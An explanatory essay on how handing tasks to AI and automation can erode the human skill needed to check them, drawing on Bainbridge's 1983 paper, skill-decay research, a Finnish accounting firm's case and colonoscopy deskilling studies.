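# How moving work to AI erodes the skill needed to oversee it

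## Why automating a task can weaken the people who check it

Many organisations rely on human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), in which a person monitors an AI system's work and can detect its errors and correct, override or stop it. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems, such as those that score credit applicants or screen job candidates, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence". These overseers often acquired their competence by doing the task themselves before the AI system took it over.

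A lawyer who drafted supply contracts for ten years might now review drafts written by an AI system her firm bought. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, describes a similar lawyer and asks at what point in two years of reviewing she would lose the feel for a strategic omission. Omissions are a good test of a reviewer because a missing clause, unlike a badly worded one, isn't on the page, and only someone who expected it will notice that it is missing.

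Two kinds of knowledge are relevant to the lawyer's job. Domain expertise is skill in the task itself, in this case drafting contracts, and people build it by doing the task and getting feedback. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and what harm they can do, and a person can learn it without drafting a contract. A lawyer with AI literacy knows that a language model may leave something out, but she needs domain expertise to know what this particular contract should contain.

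### The argument step by step

The worry about her job is a chain of five claims, and each can turn out false in a given workplace.

1. AI takes over the task. This is false where the system does only part of it, say the standard clauses, and the lawyers still write whatever needs judgement.
2. The people who did the task practise it less. An employer can prevent this by supplying practice in another form. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, suggest simulations, independent diagnosis and designed exercises, and add that counting course hours does not establish that anyone has learned anything.
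3. Their skill decays, or in the case of newcomers never forms. This is false if the skill is durable, if reviewing exercises it well enough, or if the AI system itself teaches. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, mention adaptive tutoring systems that could do the last of these for doctors.
4. Judging the output needs that skill. This is false where errors come to light by other means: the columns of a ledger do not add up, or a program fails its tests.
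5. Oversight therefore weakens, while the organisation chart still shows an overseer. Even if everything before it holds, this fails where a separate check catches the same errors, or where the organisation tests its reviewers and acts on the results.

Step 5 predicts a fall only in the lawyer's unaided performance, meaning how well she finds errors with the AI switched off. She and the AI together may well catch more errors than she used to catch alone. Gan and Gan use the term verification capacity for the organisational equivalent, which is the ability of an organisation's staff to detect a specified kind of error without the usual automated check. Whether clients end up with worse contracts depends on how often the system makes mistakes that nothing else would catch.

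### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

The argument is much older than current AI. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, set out most of it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. She observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and she thought automation made people worse at both.

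She argues that monitoring can erode the skill an operator needs to take over. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, whereas under an inexperienced one it swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills, especially their fine timing, deteriorate without use, so an operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be a beginner again without knowing it. He will also probably be taking over when something has gone wrong with the process, which calls for more skill than an ordinary shift.

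Bainbridge argued that knowledge also depends on practice. People quickly recall what they use often, and operators come to understand a plant only by using their knowledge and getting feedback on whether it worked. She doubted that classroom teaching could replace this, since trainees without practical exercises would understand little of the theory and remember less. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

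Bainbridge identified two problems with asking people to monitor automated systems. The better known is attention. When very little happens on a display, even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching it for more than about half an hour. Alarms can replace the constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm has stopped working. The other problem is judgement. The employer installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors, and faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was not good enough for the problem to begin with, it is unclear what standard the operator should use.

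Only some of this applies to the lawyer. A contract is full of text, and she can read it as slowly as her deadlines allow, so the half-hour limit on watching a quiet display has little bearing on her work. The problem of judgement applies to the extent that the system drafts better than she does. The point about skill also applies if knowledge of contracts fades the way knowledge of an industrial plant does, but Bainbridge had no evidence about that.

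She ran no experiment for the paper. Her comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators came from studies in a 1974 book edited by Edwards and Lees, and the limit on attention came from Mackworth's vigilance research, published in 1950. She gave no data for her worry about later generations. Some of the work she cited complicates her case. Ephrath and Young found in 1981 that people controlled a single loop better by hand, but that overall control was better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, which was a more complex setting.

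Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, places Bainbridge's paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Investigators had named operator errors among the accident's causes, and managers, designers and regulators were calling for systems without operators. Bainbridge explained why removing operators from routine control would leave the hardest situations to the people with the least practice. By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works that cited her. The citations show her influence, but her claim about fading skill still needed testing.

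### Doing the task and judging the result

Step 4, that judging a piece of work takes the skill of producing it, is perhaps the least obvious of the five. Gan and Gan describe an earlier study by Li Gan that separates execution, producing a first version, from evaluation, judging whether that version is correct and fit for use. The study uses this distinction to sort 19,265 task descriptions from O\*NET, the American database of occupations. The sorting describes what people do at work, but it doesn't show whether someone can stay good at evaluation after giving up execution.

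In an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, which Strauch reports, operators detected failures better when they were controlling a system by hand than when they were monitoring an automated one. But this doesn't show that anyone had lost a skill, because being involved at that moment could explain the whole difference.

Bainbridge cites studies in which simple pictures of a control panel were enough to teach people to recognise some kinds of fault, but recognition training did not prepare them for unknown faults or for choosing what to do next. The equivalent for contracts would be a checklist of standard clauses. A newcomer who has never drafted anything can use it to find a missing clause, but it doesn't help when a deal needs a clause that no earlier deal needed. If this analogy is right, step 4 holds much more for unfamiliar errors than for familiar ones.

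Evaluation also takes more than one skill, which makes headcounts misleading. Gan and Gan give the example of ICLR, a machine-learning conference where reviewers assess individual papers and area chairs reconcile the reviews and help decide which papers to accept. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions rose by 59.8 percent and the number of reviewers more than doubled. The number of area chairs grew by only 31.9 percent, so the average load per area chair rose from 11.6 submissions to 14.1. A count of reviewers and area chairs combined would not have shown this shortage.

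### How fast unused skill fades

There is a large body of research on step 3, most of it older than generative AI. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that trained people, left them without practice for a while and tested them again. Across all intervals, the average loss was 0.95 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). For gaps of more than a year, their results table gives a loss of about 1.3, though the abstract gives 1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 1.3 would put the average person below about 90% of the scores people achieved straight after training.

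The year-long figure rests on three results. Half of the 178 results come from gaps of a week or less, and 88 percent of the data are from laboratory studies. Loss tends to be greater after longer gaps, but it does not grow steadily. It was about 1.5 for gaps of one to two weeks and 0.65 for gaps of one to three months, presumably because different studies used very different tasks. The figures therefore can't reliably predict how much skill will be lost after a given time.

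In the 1998 data from Arthur and colleagues, performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones. The loss was 1.00 when the measure was accuracy and 0.32 when it was speed. Reading a contract for errors is cognitive work judged by accuracy, so it belongs to the group with the larger loss in both comparisons. These figures combine all the intervals studied, so some of the contrast may reflect differences in how long people went without practice. A separate meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also links greater cognitive demands to greater loss. The two analyses differ on fixed sequences such as preflight checks, which held up better than open-ended tasks in the 1998 data and worse in the other analysis. Arthur and colleagues suspected that their own result came from the mix of tasks, since their open-ended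 tasks were mostly cognitive.

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a newer and larger analysis, gives the clearest rates, but it covers only skills with a movement component. Drawing on 457 reports, it estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of what they gained in training after about 6.5 months when the measure is accuracy and about 13 months when it is speed. Tatel (2023), in a dissertation on the same subject, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, explains the restriction to movement skills with the old distinction between "knowing that" and "knowing how": a novice chef may have memorised every step of a difficult recipe and still be unable to cook it under time pressure. Tatel left out tests in which people only recite the steps or recognise a right answer. Such an analysis would not cover contract review. Much of AI literacy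 is "knowing that", and it concerns the tool rather than the task. Whether it can still make up for missing experience is an empirical question.

*Competence retention in safety-critical professions* (Vlasblom et al., 2020) reviewed 40 studies, published since 2010, of professions where mistakes endanger people. Most found that competence declines over time. The rate depended on the quality of the initial training, practice or refresher courses, the person and the complexity of the task. Novices lost the skill faster if they did not practise after their initial training. All but one of the studies were medical, so the review offers little evidence about law or accounting.

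It is uncertain how much of this applies to a reviewer, because most of these studies tested people who had stopped using a skill, and the lawyer still reads contracts every day. She also has ten years of drafting experience, while a laboratory subject may have had an afternoon of practice. Earlier reviews held that continuing to practice a skill after first mastering it protects the skill more than anything else does, but only 30 of the 178 results in the 1998 analysis included any information about such practice. The research gives good reason to expect some loss of skill in people who move from doing to checking, but it doesn't show how quickly that loss would occur.

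Some evidence goes against this expectation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. It also cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies, covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. The students were still being taught, and the third analysis concerns general mental decline, so neither finding is about professionals who hand over the core of their job. Still, people who predicted that a tool would make its users stupid have often been wrong. Generative AI might differ because it can also do the composing, which earlier tools for storage and arithmetic left to the person. Margondai and colleagues treat that as a hypothesis with limited support so far. They describe the most discussed field evidence,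 a fall in polyp detection among doctors whose clinics had introduced AI, as contested.

### Four reasons for the same missed error

Suppose a firm's AI system drafts a supply contract for a client buying parts, and leaves out the cap on the supplier's annual price increases. The reviewer approves the draft, and the client signs it. There are at least four possible explanations for why the reviewer approved the draft, and the firm would have to respond differently to each.

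The reviewer may once have been able to spot the gap. She drafted such caps for years but has not written one in the past two, and she no longer notices the gap when she reads. This is deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. She needs to draft regularly without the system and have someone review the result.

Or the reviewer may have joined the firm after the system arrived and never drafted a supply contract. He doesn't notice that the cap is missing because he never learned that it belongs there. This is called never-skilling, because the AI did the work he would have learned from. Natali and colleagues call it "upskilling inhibition" and consider trainee doctors especially exposed, because they build expertise by handling progressively harder cases under supervision. A refresher course wouldn't help the reviewer because he never learned the skill, so he needs an apprenticeship.

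A third reviewer is in full practice, and would have included the cap if she had written the draft herself. But the system has been right for months and its summary lists no problems, so she skims. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output, or its failure to flag a problem, without adequate checking. *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55 percent, even though the information needed to catch the error was available to them. More drafting practice would do little for this reviewer. Telling her to be careful may not help much either. Gan and Gan, citing Parasuraman and Manzey, report that experts show the bias too and that training and instructions have not prevented it. A change in procedure is more likely to help, such as requiring her to list the terms the deal needs before she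 can open the draft.

The last reviewer is skilled and suspicious, and he notices that there is no cap. But the system also handled the correspondence with the supplier, which he has not followed, so he wrongly assumes that the client gave up the cap in return for a lower starting price. He has lost track of the current situation. Bainbridge described the same problem in control rooms, where manual operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. This reviewer needs the file and the time to read it.

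Some of these cases can be separated by planting an omission in a draft, giving reviewers the complete file without the system's summary, and seeing who finds the gap. Reviewers who have lost the skill, or never had it, will tend to fail, and their work history shows which. Those who pass but still miss such gaps at work are deferring to the system or lack the information they need. Real cases will often be mixed, since people whose skill has faded have more reason to defer. Natali and colleagues' systematic review covers 22 medical papers, some of which treat over-reliance on AI as a cause of deskilling and others as a consequence. The papers are interview studies, reviews, essays and opinion pieces, so they are better evidence of what doctors and scholars fear than of actual skill loss.

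### How changes in staffing reach oversight

So far the example has followed one lawyer. When AI takes over a task, a firm usually also changes who works on what. Economists call this movement of workers between tasks, jobs and firms "reallocation", and it affects oversight in three ways.

Suppose two of the firm's six contract lawyers become reviewers. They bring their expertise, but they start to get out of practice once they stop drafting. Natali and colleagues describe this change in medicine, where doctors move from diagnosing patients to validating the system's recommendations. Any loss of skill is gradual, so in the first year the firm has two excellent reviewers.

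Three others move to litigation or leave for another employer. Their skill may be intact, but the people checking contracts lose access to it immediately. The loss can go unnoticed for a long time because the remaining reviewers can handle the normal load. The shortage appears when the AI system is down for a week or a difficult draft needs a second opinion. The firm can at least call back any of the three who still work there.

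The sixth is due to retire, and the firm decides not to hire the trainee who would have replaced her. No current employee loses any skill as a result, so testing the staff would not reveal the effect. It appears years later, when the two reviewers retire and no one left at the firm has ever drafted a supply contract. Hiring the trainee would not be enough to prevent this if the system did all the drafting and the seniors no longer needed help. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, made this point in *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, published in Communications of the ACM. He said that AI often lets senior engineers work faster and better but can undercut younger colleagues who learn by working alongside them.

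## An accounting firm that withdrew its software

The contract lawyer is an invented example, but an accounting firm in Northern Europe had a similar problem with real clients. For years its staff used a program to account for clients' buildings, vehicles and machinery. The firm withdrew the program in 2015, and its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) reconstructed what had happened. They found the case by accident while asking the firm's accountants about automation in general. Three experienced accountants said they were struggling with a task the software used to do.

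The firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units does the accounts of other companies, including energy companies with complex needs. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between November 2016 and September 2020. Thirteen worked at AccComp, two at the company that sold the software and one at the national association of accounting firms. The researchers sorted the transcripts by theme, then used system dynamics to draw a diagram of feedback loops. Unlike system dynamics simulations, the diagram contains no equations, and each arrow is a judgement about what influenced what.

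### What the software did

A company that buys a machine spreads the cost over the years it uses it, and accountants call each year's share depreciation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, explains why depreciation is hard to handle in Finland. A company may record depreciation in its accounts that it does not yet claim for tax, so somebody has to keep track of the difference. If nobody does, the difference builds up over the years until it is hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, and accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

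Until 2008, AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. With the new software, they entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the software calculated the rest and produced a report laid out like the tax form. The vendor updated the software whenever the law changed. The reports also contained answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and an accountant the researchers call Mary remembered pasting the answers into her replies.

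AccComp took some steps to preserve its staff's knowledge. One accountant, the "key user", attended outside training and then taught the others. The software also had a help function that explained its calculations. But the outside training was optional for everyone else, nobody assessed their skills, and they rarely opened the help function. Another accountant, Amy, often stopped listening during internal training because the software would handle the changes.

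### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015 the managers replaced several systems with a single one for uniformity. The new system had no functions specific to fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences between depreciation in the accounts and depreciation for tax. The software had done this automatically, and Amy said the staff had not known it had to be done. Before the switch, they could not tell the managers which functions to keep. One accountant recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the new system could do without, which turned out to be the recording of these differences.

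AccComp had to call in the vendor's consultants to trace the differences and correct the tax reports. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed assets well, asked one of her accountants where certain numbers in a tax report came from. The accountant said they came from the software's report.

The accountants then relearned the work. They studied tax rules and the software's manual, and used old client files and exported spreadsheets to work out how the software had reached its figures. The firm sent them on courses, which were now compulsory, and had them write their own manuals. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, though the accountant who used to handle fixed assets alongside her other work now spent most of her time on them.

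### How reliance feeds on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with a loop that begins with a tedious task. Accountants can make the task easier by becoming good at it, which takes time, or by handing it to software, which helps immediately. AccComp's accountants handed it over, the software worked, and they stopped worrying about it. The researchers call this complacency, which means assuming all is well without knowing whether it is.

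Complacency weakened three habits that had kept the accountants skilled. They lost track of how the software turned the data they entered into a report. They stopped keeping up with tax law because the vendor did that. And they sent reports to the tax agency without checking them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. Without these habits, they forgot what they had known and did not learn what was new. In the model, this loss of skill makes the task harder, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

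A second loop involved the managers. Because the software freed time for other work and caused no visible trouble, they saw no reason to enforce training. The accountants' habits weakened further, and knowledge of fixed assets became concentrated in the key user.

The interviews give good evidence that the accountants relied on the software, stopped checking it and later struggled without it. The evidence is weaker for the last link in this loop, from lost skill back to greater reliance. While the software was doing the task, the accountants had no chance to notice that it had become harder for them. They noticed after the withdrawal and pleaded with the managers to automate the work again, but the managers refused because they thought accountants should have the skill themselves. The evidence from before 2015 fits a steady decline in skill about as well as a self-reinforcing one.

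### Why nobody noticed

While the software ran, an accountant who understood fixed assets and one who did not would have sent in the same report. The tax office and the auditors had no complaints. Errors in the reports had been frequent before 2008, and the software eliminated them, so from the outside the accountants seemed to have become better at their jobs. The help function may have added to their confidence, because they could always look something up if they needed to. Esko Penttinen, one of the researchers, called the system "too perfect" in an interview with Athow (2025), *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating ...*

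Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest that studies of business software disagree partly because workers can lose a skill without anyone realising it until the software is gone. The 2018 paper cites Sayed, who found no deskilling among users of company-wide planning systems, and Orellana, who found that people knew less about the task but more about the system. The explanation is plausible, but it could be used to dismiss any study that found no loss. To settle the matter, researchers would have to test how workers perform without the software while it is still in use. Gan and Gan discuss how to measure unaided performance.

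### A plausible figure that is wrong

An example with invented numbers and simplified rules shows what a reviewer of such reports needs to know. A client buys a machine for €120,000 on 1 January and expects to use it for ten years, so its accounts show depreciation of €12,000 a year. On 1 July of the fourth year, it decides to close the plant in three years, so the machine has only three years of use left. The remaining €78,000 of the cost is spread over those three years, at €26,000 a year, or €13,000 for the second half of the fourth year. Adding €6,000 for the first half brings that year's depreciation to €19,000.

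Suppose the tax rule lets the client deduct 25 percent of the remaining balance each year, however long the machine will last. The last column of the table adds up the differences between the two.

| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Accumulated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €12,000 | €30,000 | €18,000 |
| 2 | €12,000 | €22,500 | €28,500 |
| 3 | €12,000 | €16,875 | €33,375 |
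| 4, correct | €19,000 | €12,656 | €27,031 |
| 4, change missed | €12,000 | €12,656 | €34,031 |

If nobody enters the change, the report shows €12,000 for the fourth year. That figure matches the three years before it and is close to the tax figure, so a reviewer who only looks for something odd will approve it. To catch the error, she has to know that the plant is closing and that a shorter life raises depreciation from the date of the decision. She also has to know that the client spreads the remaining cost, not the original price, over the new period. She is unlikely to ask about the closure unless she knows that it matters.

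AccComp's error was more basic, because nobody was recording the last column. Even if every depreciation figure for the first three years was correct, the accounts would still have been missing a difference of €33,375. As with the missing contract clause, only a reviewer who expected the column would notice it was missing.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is needed and have the power to take it. AccComp's accountants always had the power, because they submitted the reports themselves.

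### How much one firm can show

Nobody tested the accountants before, during or after their use of the software, so the study cannot show how much skill they lost. Errors were frequent before 2008, so the accountants might have made some of the post-2015 mistakes back then too. The study has no count of errors from either period.

It is also unclear how much of the trouble came from deskilling. The researchers use "skill erosion" for both losing a skill and failing to develop one. Only four of the people they interviewed had experienced it themselves, and according to the 2018 paper, one accountant had never handled fixed assets before the software came. She is a case of never-skilling, and she was the one who said that the staff had not known about the missing step. The key user then left, taking knowledge that the firm still had. Deskilling, never-skilling and this departure probably all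 contributed, but the interviews can't separate their effects.

By 2020 the accountants were recalling attitudes from up to twelve years earlier, and the details vary. The 2018 paper says AccComp used the software for over a decade, but the 2023 paper says seven years. The 2023 paper also says the first questions about the balance sheets came some months after the switch, while one accountant remembered noticing the missing entries only after a year. In the 2017 interviews, the researchers avoided the term "skill erosion" unless the interviewee used it. Their 2020 questions were less neutral; they asked, for example, why the software had reduced the accountants' ability to handle complex cases.

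Rinta-Kahila and colleagues later presented their model to two people at each of two other accounting companies, who found it understandable and relevant. This is some evidence that accountants elsewhere recognise the problem. But the researchers had chosen people interested in skill erosion and sent them a summary of the model in advance, so the participants' agreement is only weak evidence that the model is correct.

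The accountants had stopped checking while the software was in use, which is automation bias, but by all accounts the reports were right. The case therefore doesn't show that human oversight let errors through. The harm came when the accountants had to do the work themselves. It isn't clear that AccComp was worse off overall. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* (Rinta-Kahila, 2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial. The study does not quantify the time it saved or the cost of the corrections and retraining.

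### From fixed rules to AI

The software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning, as Rinta-Kahila points out, so it is uncertain how far the loop applies to current AI. The accountants became complacent because the software was almost never wrong, and a language model that makes obvious mistakes every week might keep its reviewers more alert. But recovery could be harder. AccComp's accountants could work out the software's rules from old files, whereas a firm that gave up a language model would have past outputs with no set of rules behind them. *The AI paradox* (2026) is one attempt to add this opacity to the theory. It describes a cycle in which automation and opacity together erode professional expertise, but it is a conceptual article and leaves testing to future research.

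A firm may also lose a working system without deciding to withdraw it. Joona Ruissalo, another of the researchers, told Athow that a prompt that has long given accurate results can stop doing so when the vendor changes the underlying model. Staff who had stopped looking closely at the results would then struggle to notice. He suggested that firms set up training environments without automation and regularly ask employees to justify an output. Penttinen said the team was writing a paper on such checks.

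Later work has extended the argument more than it has tested the loop. The researchers have turned the case into teaching material that covers language models (Rinta-Kahila, Ruissalo and colleagues, *Navigating the Challenges of Cognitive Automation*). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the concern about fading skill to AI agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drawing on earlier studies, it adds that experts also rely on AI too much, especially just outside their own field, for example when an experienced programmer has an agent write code in an unfamiliar language.

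*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) comes closer to a test because it followed people's problem-solving over three rounds. Participants' confidence in solving difficult problems on their own fell from 90.0 to 72.7 percent, and their confidence in verifying answers to such problems also fell substantially. The paper interprets this as skill erosion, but the participants may instead have become more realistic about their abilities. Confidence is a poor measure of skill, and AccComp's accountants, for example, felt no concern while their skills were fading.

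## Doctors who searched for polyps with AI and then without it

Unlike AccComp, which had no record of how well its accountants worked without the software, colonoscopy clinics routinely count what their doctors find. Researchers can therefore compare doctors' unaided performance before and after a clinic introduces AI.

### What the clinics count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall on a screen as she slowly withdraws the tube. She is looking for polyps, especially adenomas, which can develop into cancer over five to ten years. Removing an adenoma prevents this, but doctors miss 10 to 20 percent of adenomas according to Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, and 20 to 26 percent according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted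 Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection* (2026). Some of the missed adenomas lie behind folds, out of the camera's view, and others appear on the screen but the doctor doesn't recognise them.

The usual measure of a doctor's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of her colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma. According to Zhang and colleagues, each additional percentage point is associated with a 3 percent lower risk that a patient will develop bowel cancer after the examination. The rate counts patients rather than adenomas, so a doctor who finds one adenoma and misses three others in the same patient scores the same as one who finds all four.

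Computer-aided detection is software that analyses the camera image during the examination and draws a box around anything that resembles a polyp. The doctor still steers the camera, decides whether the box contains a polyp and removes the polyp if there is one. The software takes over only the spotting, and it can spot polyps only where the doctor has brought the bowel wall into view.

### A fall at four Polish centres

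*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in November and December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system. They then compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the introduction with those the same doctors did without AI in the three months after.

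Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, with the software off, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). The drop was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him.

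The doctors' detection of the most dangerous growths did not measurably decline. They found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and cancers in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a decline, but the decline the study detected was in ordinary adenomas.

The decline was also uneven. The rate fell from 39.7 to 27.6 percent at one centre and from 24.7 to 20.2 percent at the other three combined, though chance could explain the smaller drop. Among the five female doctors it fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, and among the 14 male doctors from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. Budzyń and colleagues suggest regression to the mean, in which groups that stand out in one period, partly by luck, tend to be closer to the average in the next. That could explain why the best performers fell furthest, but not why the overall average fell.

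### What else changed that winter

The study compares an autumn with the winter that followed, so anything else that changed between them could look like an effect of AI.

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which would tend to lower the detection rate, since the doctors found adenomas in 14.8 percent of patients under 60 and 35.6 percent of the rest. The share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 percent, which would tend to raise the rate, since men have more adenomas. Adjusting for both changes barely altered the odds ratio. But the researchers adjusted for age only by whether a patient was under 60, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37 percent of the patients.

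On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity for more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopy, and the number of these examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, counting those done with and without the software. Patients from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have hurried, though the extra patients partly replaced screening patients, so the doctors were not necessarily busier. The researchers had no withdrawal times, which would have shown how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which each additional minute of clear inspection was associated with 49 percent higher odds of finding an adenoma.

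The doctors are less likely to have picked which patients to examine without AI, because that depended on the date. But they knew when the software was off and may have made less effort on those days. Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, down from 28.4 percent before they had any software. If they had slackened only when the software was off, its help should have raised their detection rate above the old one when it was on. It seems more likely that the software helped somewhat, while something else lowered detection whether it was on or off. A change in patients, faster inspection or a weaker search by the doctors would have that effect.

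Deskilling doesn't fit very well either, since the doctors still did 47 percent of their colonoscopies in this period without AI. In the research on movement skills described earlier, even people who stopped practising altogether took months to lose half of their training gains. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a fifth of their detection rate within about three months while still practising.

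A change of habit could happen faster. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less across the screen when AI was on. They suspect doctors start waiting for the AI to draw a box around a polyp instead of searching the image themselves. A doctor who kept this habit on days without AI would miss adenomas she could still recognise if she looked at them.

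Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. Doctors may be shifting their attention from watching every frame to exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The Polish data cannot distinguish skill reallocation from deskilling because they contain nothing on gaze or technique. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori describe their own work as hypothesis-generating.

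### A Norwegian trial that found no change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison planned in advance. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The trial ran from November 2021 to June 2025 and covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Before it began, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

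The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. An odds ratio below 1 in the table means the doctors found such polyps less often than before AI.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, with AI (95% CI) | Odds ratio, after AI (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.92 (0.76–1.12) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |
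| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.43 (1.11–1.84) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| All (13) | 29.7% | 31.5% | 30.0% | 1.09 (0.94–1.26) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but it made no clear difference for the experienced ones. After the clinics removed the software, neither group's results differed significantly from its results before AI.

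Most of the increase in the less experienced doctors' rate, to 36.3 percent after AI, comes from a change in which doctors did the colonoscopies rather than from learning. Three of the seven had started with below-average rates, and they did only 17, 25 and 14 colonoscopies in the last phase. The odds ratio of 1.03, which accounts for differences between the doctors, shows almost no gain.

That figure isn't adjusted for differences between patients, though. Pedersen and colleagues included a variable in their full model only if it showed some association with detection on its own, and the comparison of the first and last phases didn't. In the last phase, the less experienced doctors' patients had a median age of 61, up from 56, and fewer of them had inflammatory bowel disease. Both changes make a doctor more likely to find a polyp. An adjusted odds ratio would therefore probably be below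 1, so a small loss of skill is possible.

### Whether the two studies conflict

The significant fall in Poland and the lack of significant change in Norway are statistically closer than those descriptions suggest. The Polish confidence interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89 and that of the experienced Norwegian doctors from 0.76 to 1.12, so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss. At the lower end of the Norwegian interval, detection would have fallen from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large a drop as in Poland. If the true effect were the same in both countries, a gap at least this large between the two estimates would arise by chance about one time in fourteen, so the gap is only weak evidence of a real difference.

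The studies also measured different things. The Polish study counted adenomas of any size, once a pathologist had confirmed them. The Norwegian study counted only polyps that the doctors themselves estimated to be at least 5 millimetres. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that many of the growths doctors find with AI are very small adenomas. If these are also what doctors overlook once they are used to AI, the Norwegian measure would leave out much of the loss.

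Timing may also matter. The Polish doctors switched between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian ones had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade after the software is gone. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill, but neither study followed doctors both while they were switching and after they had stopped.

The experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software. It didn't help them find more polyps, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. AI also made no difference to adenoma detection in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (2026), a randomised trial with highly experienced endoscopists. Doctors who ignore a tool lose little when it is removed, so the Norwegian result is weak evidence about experienced doctors who do come to depend on AI.

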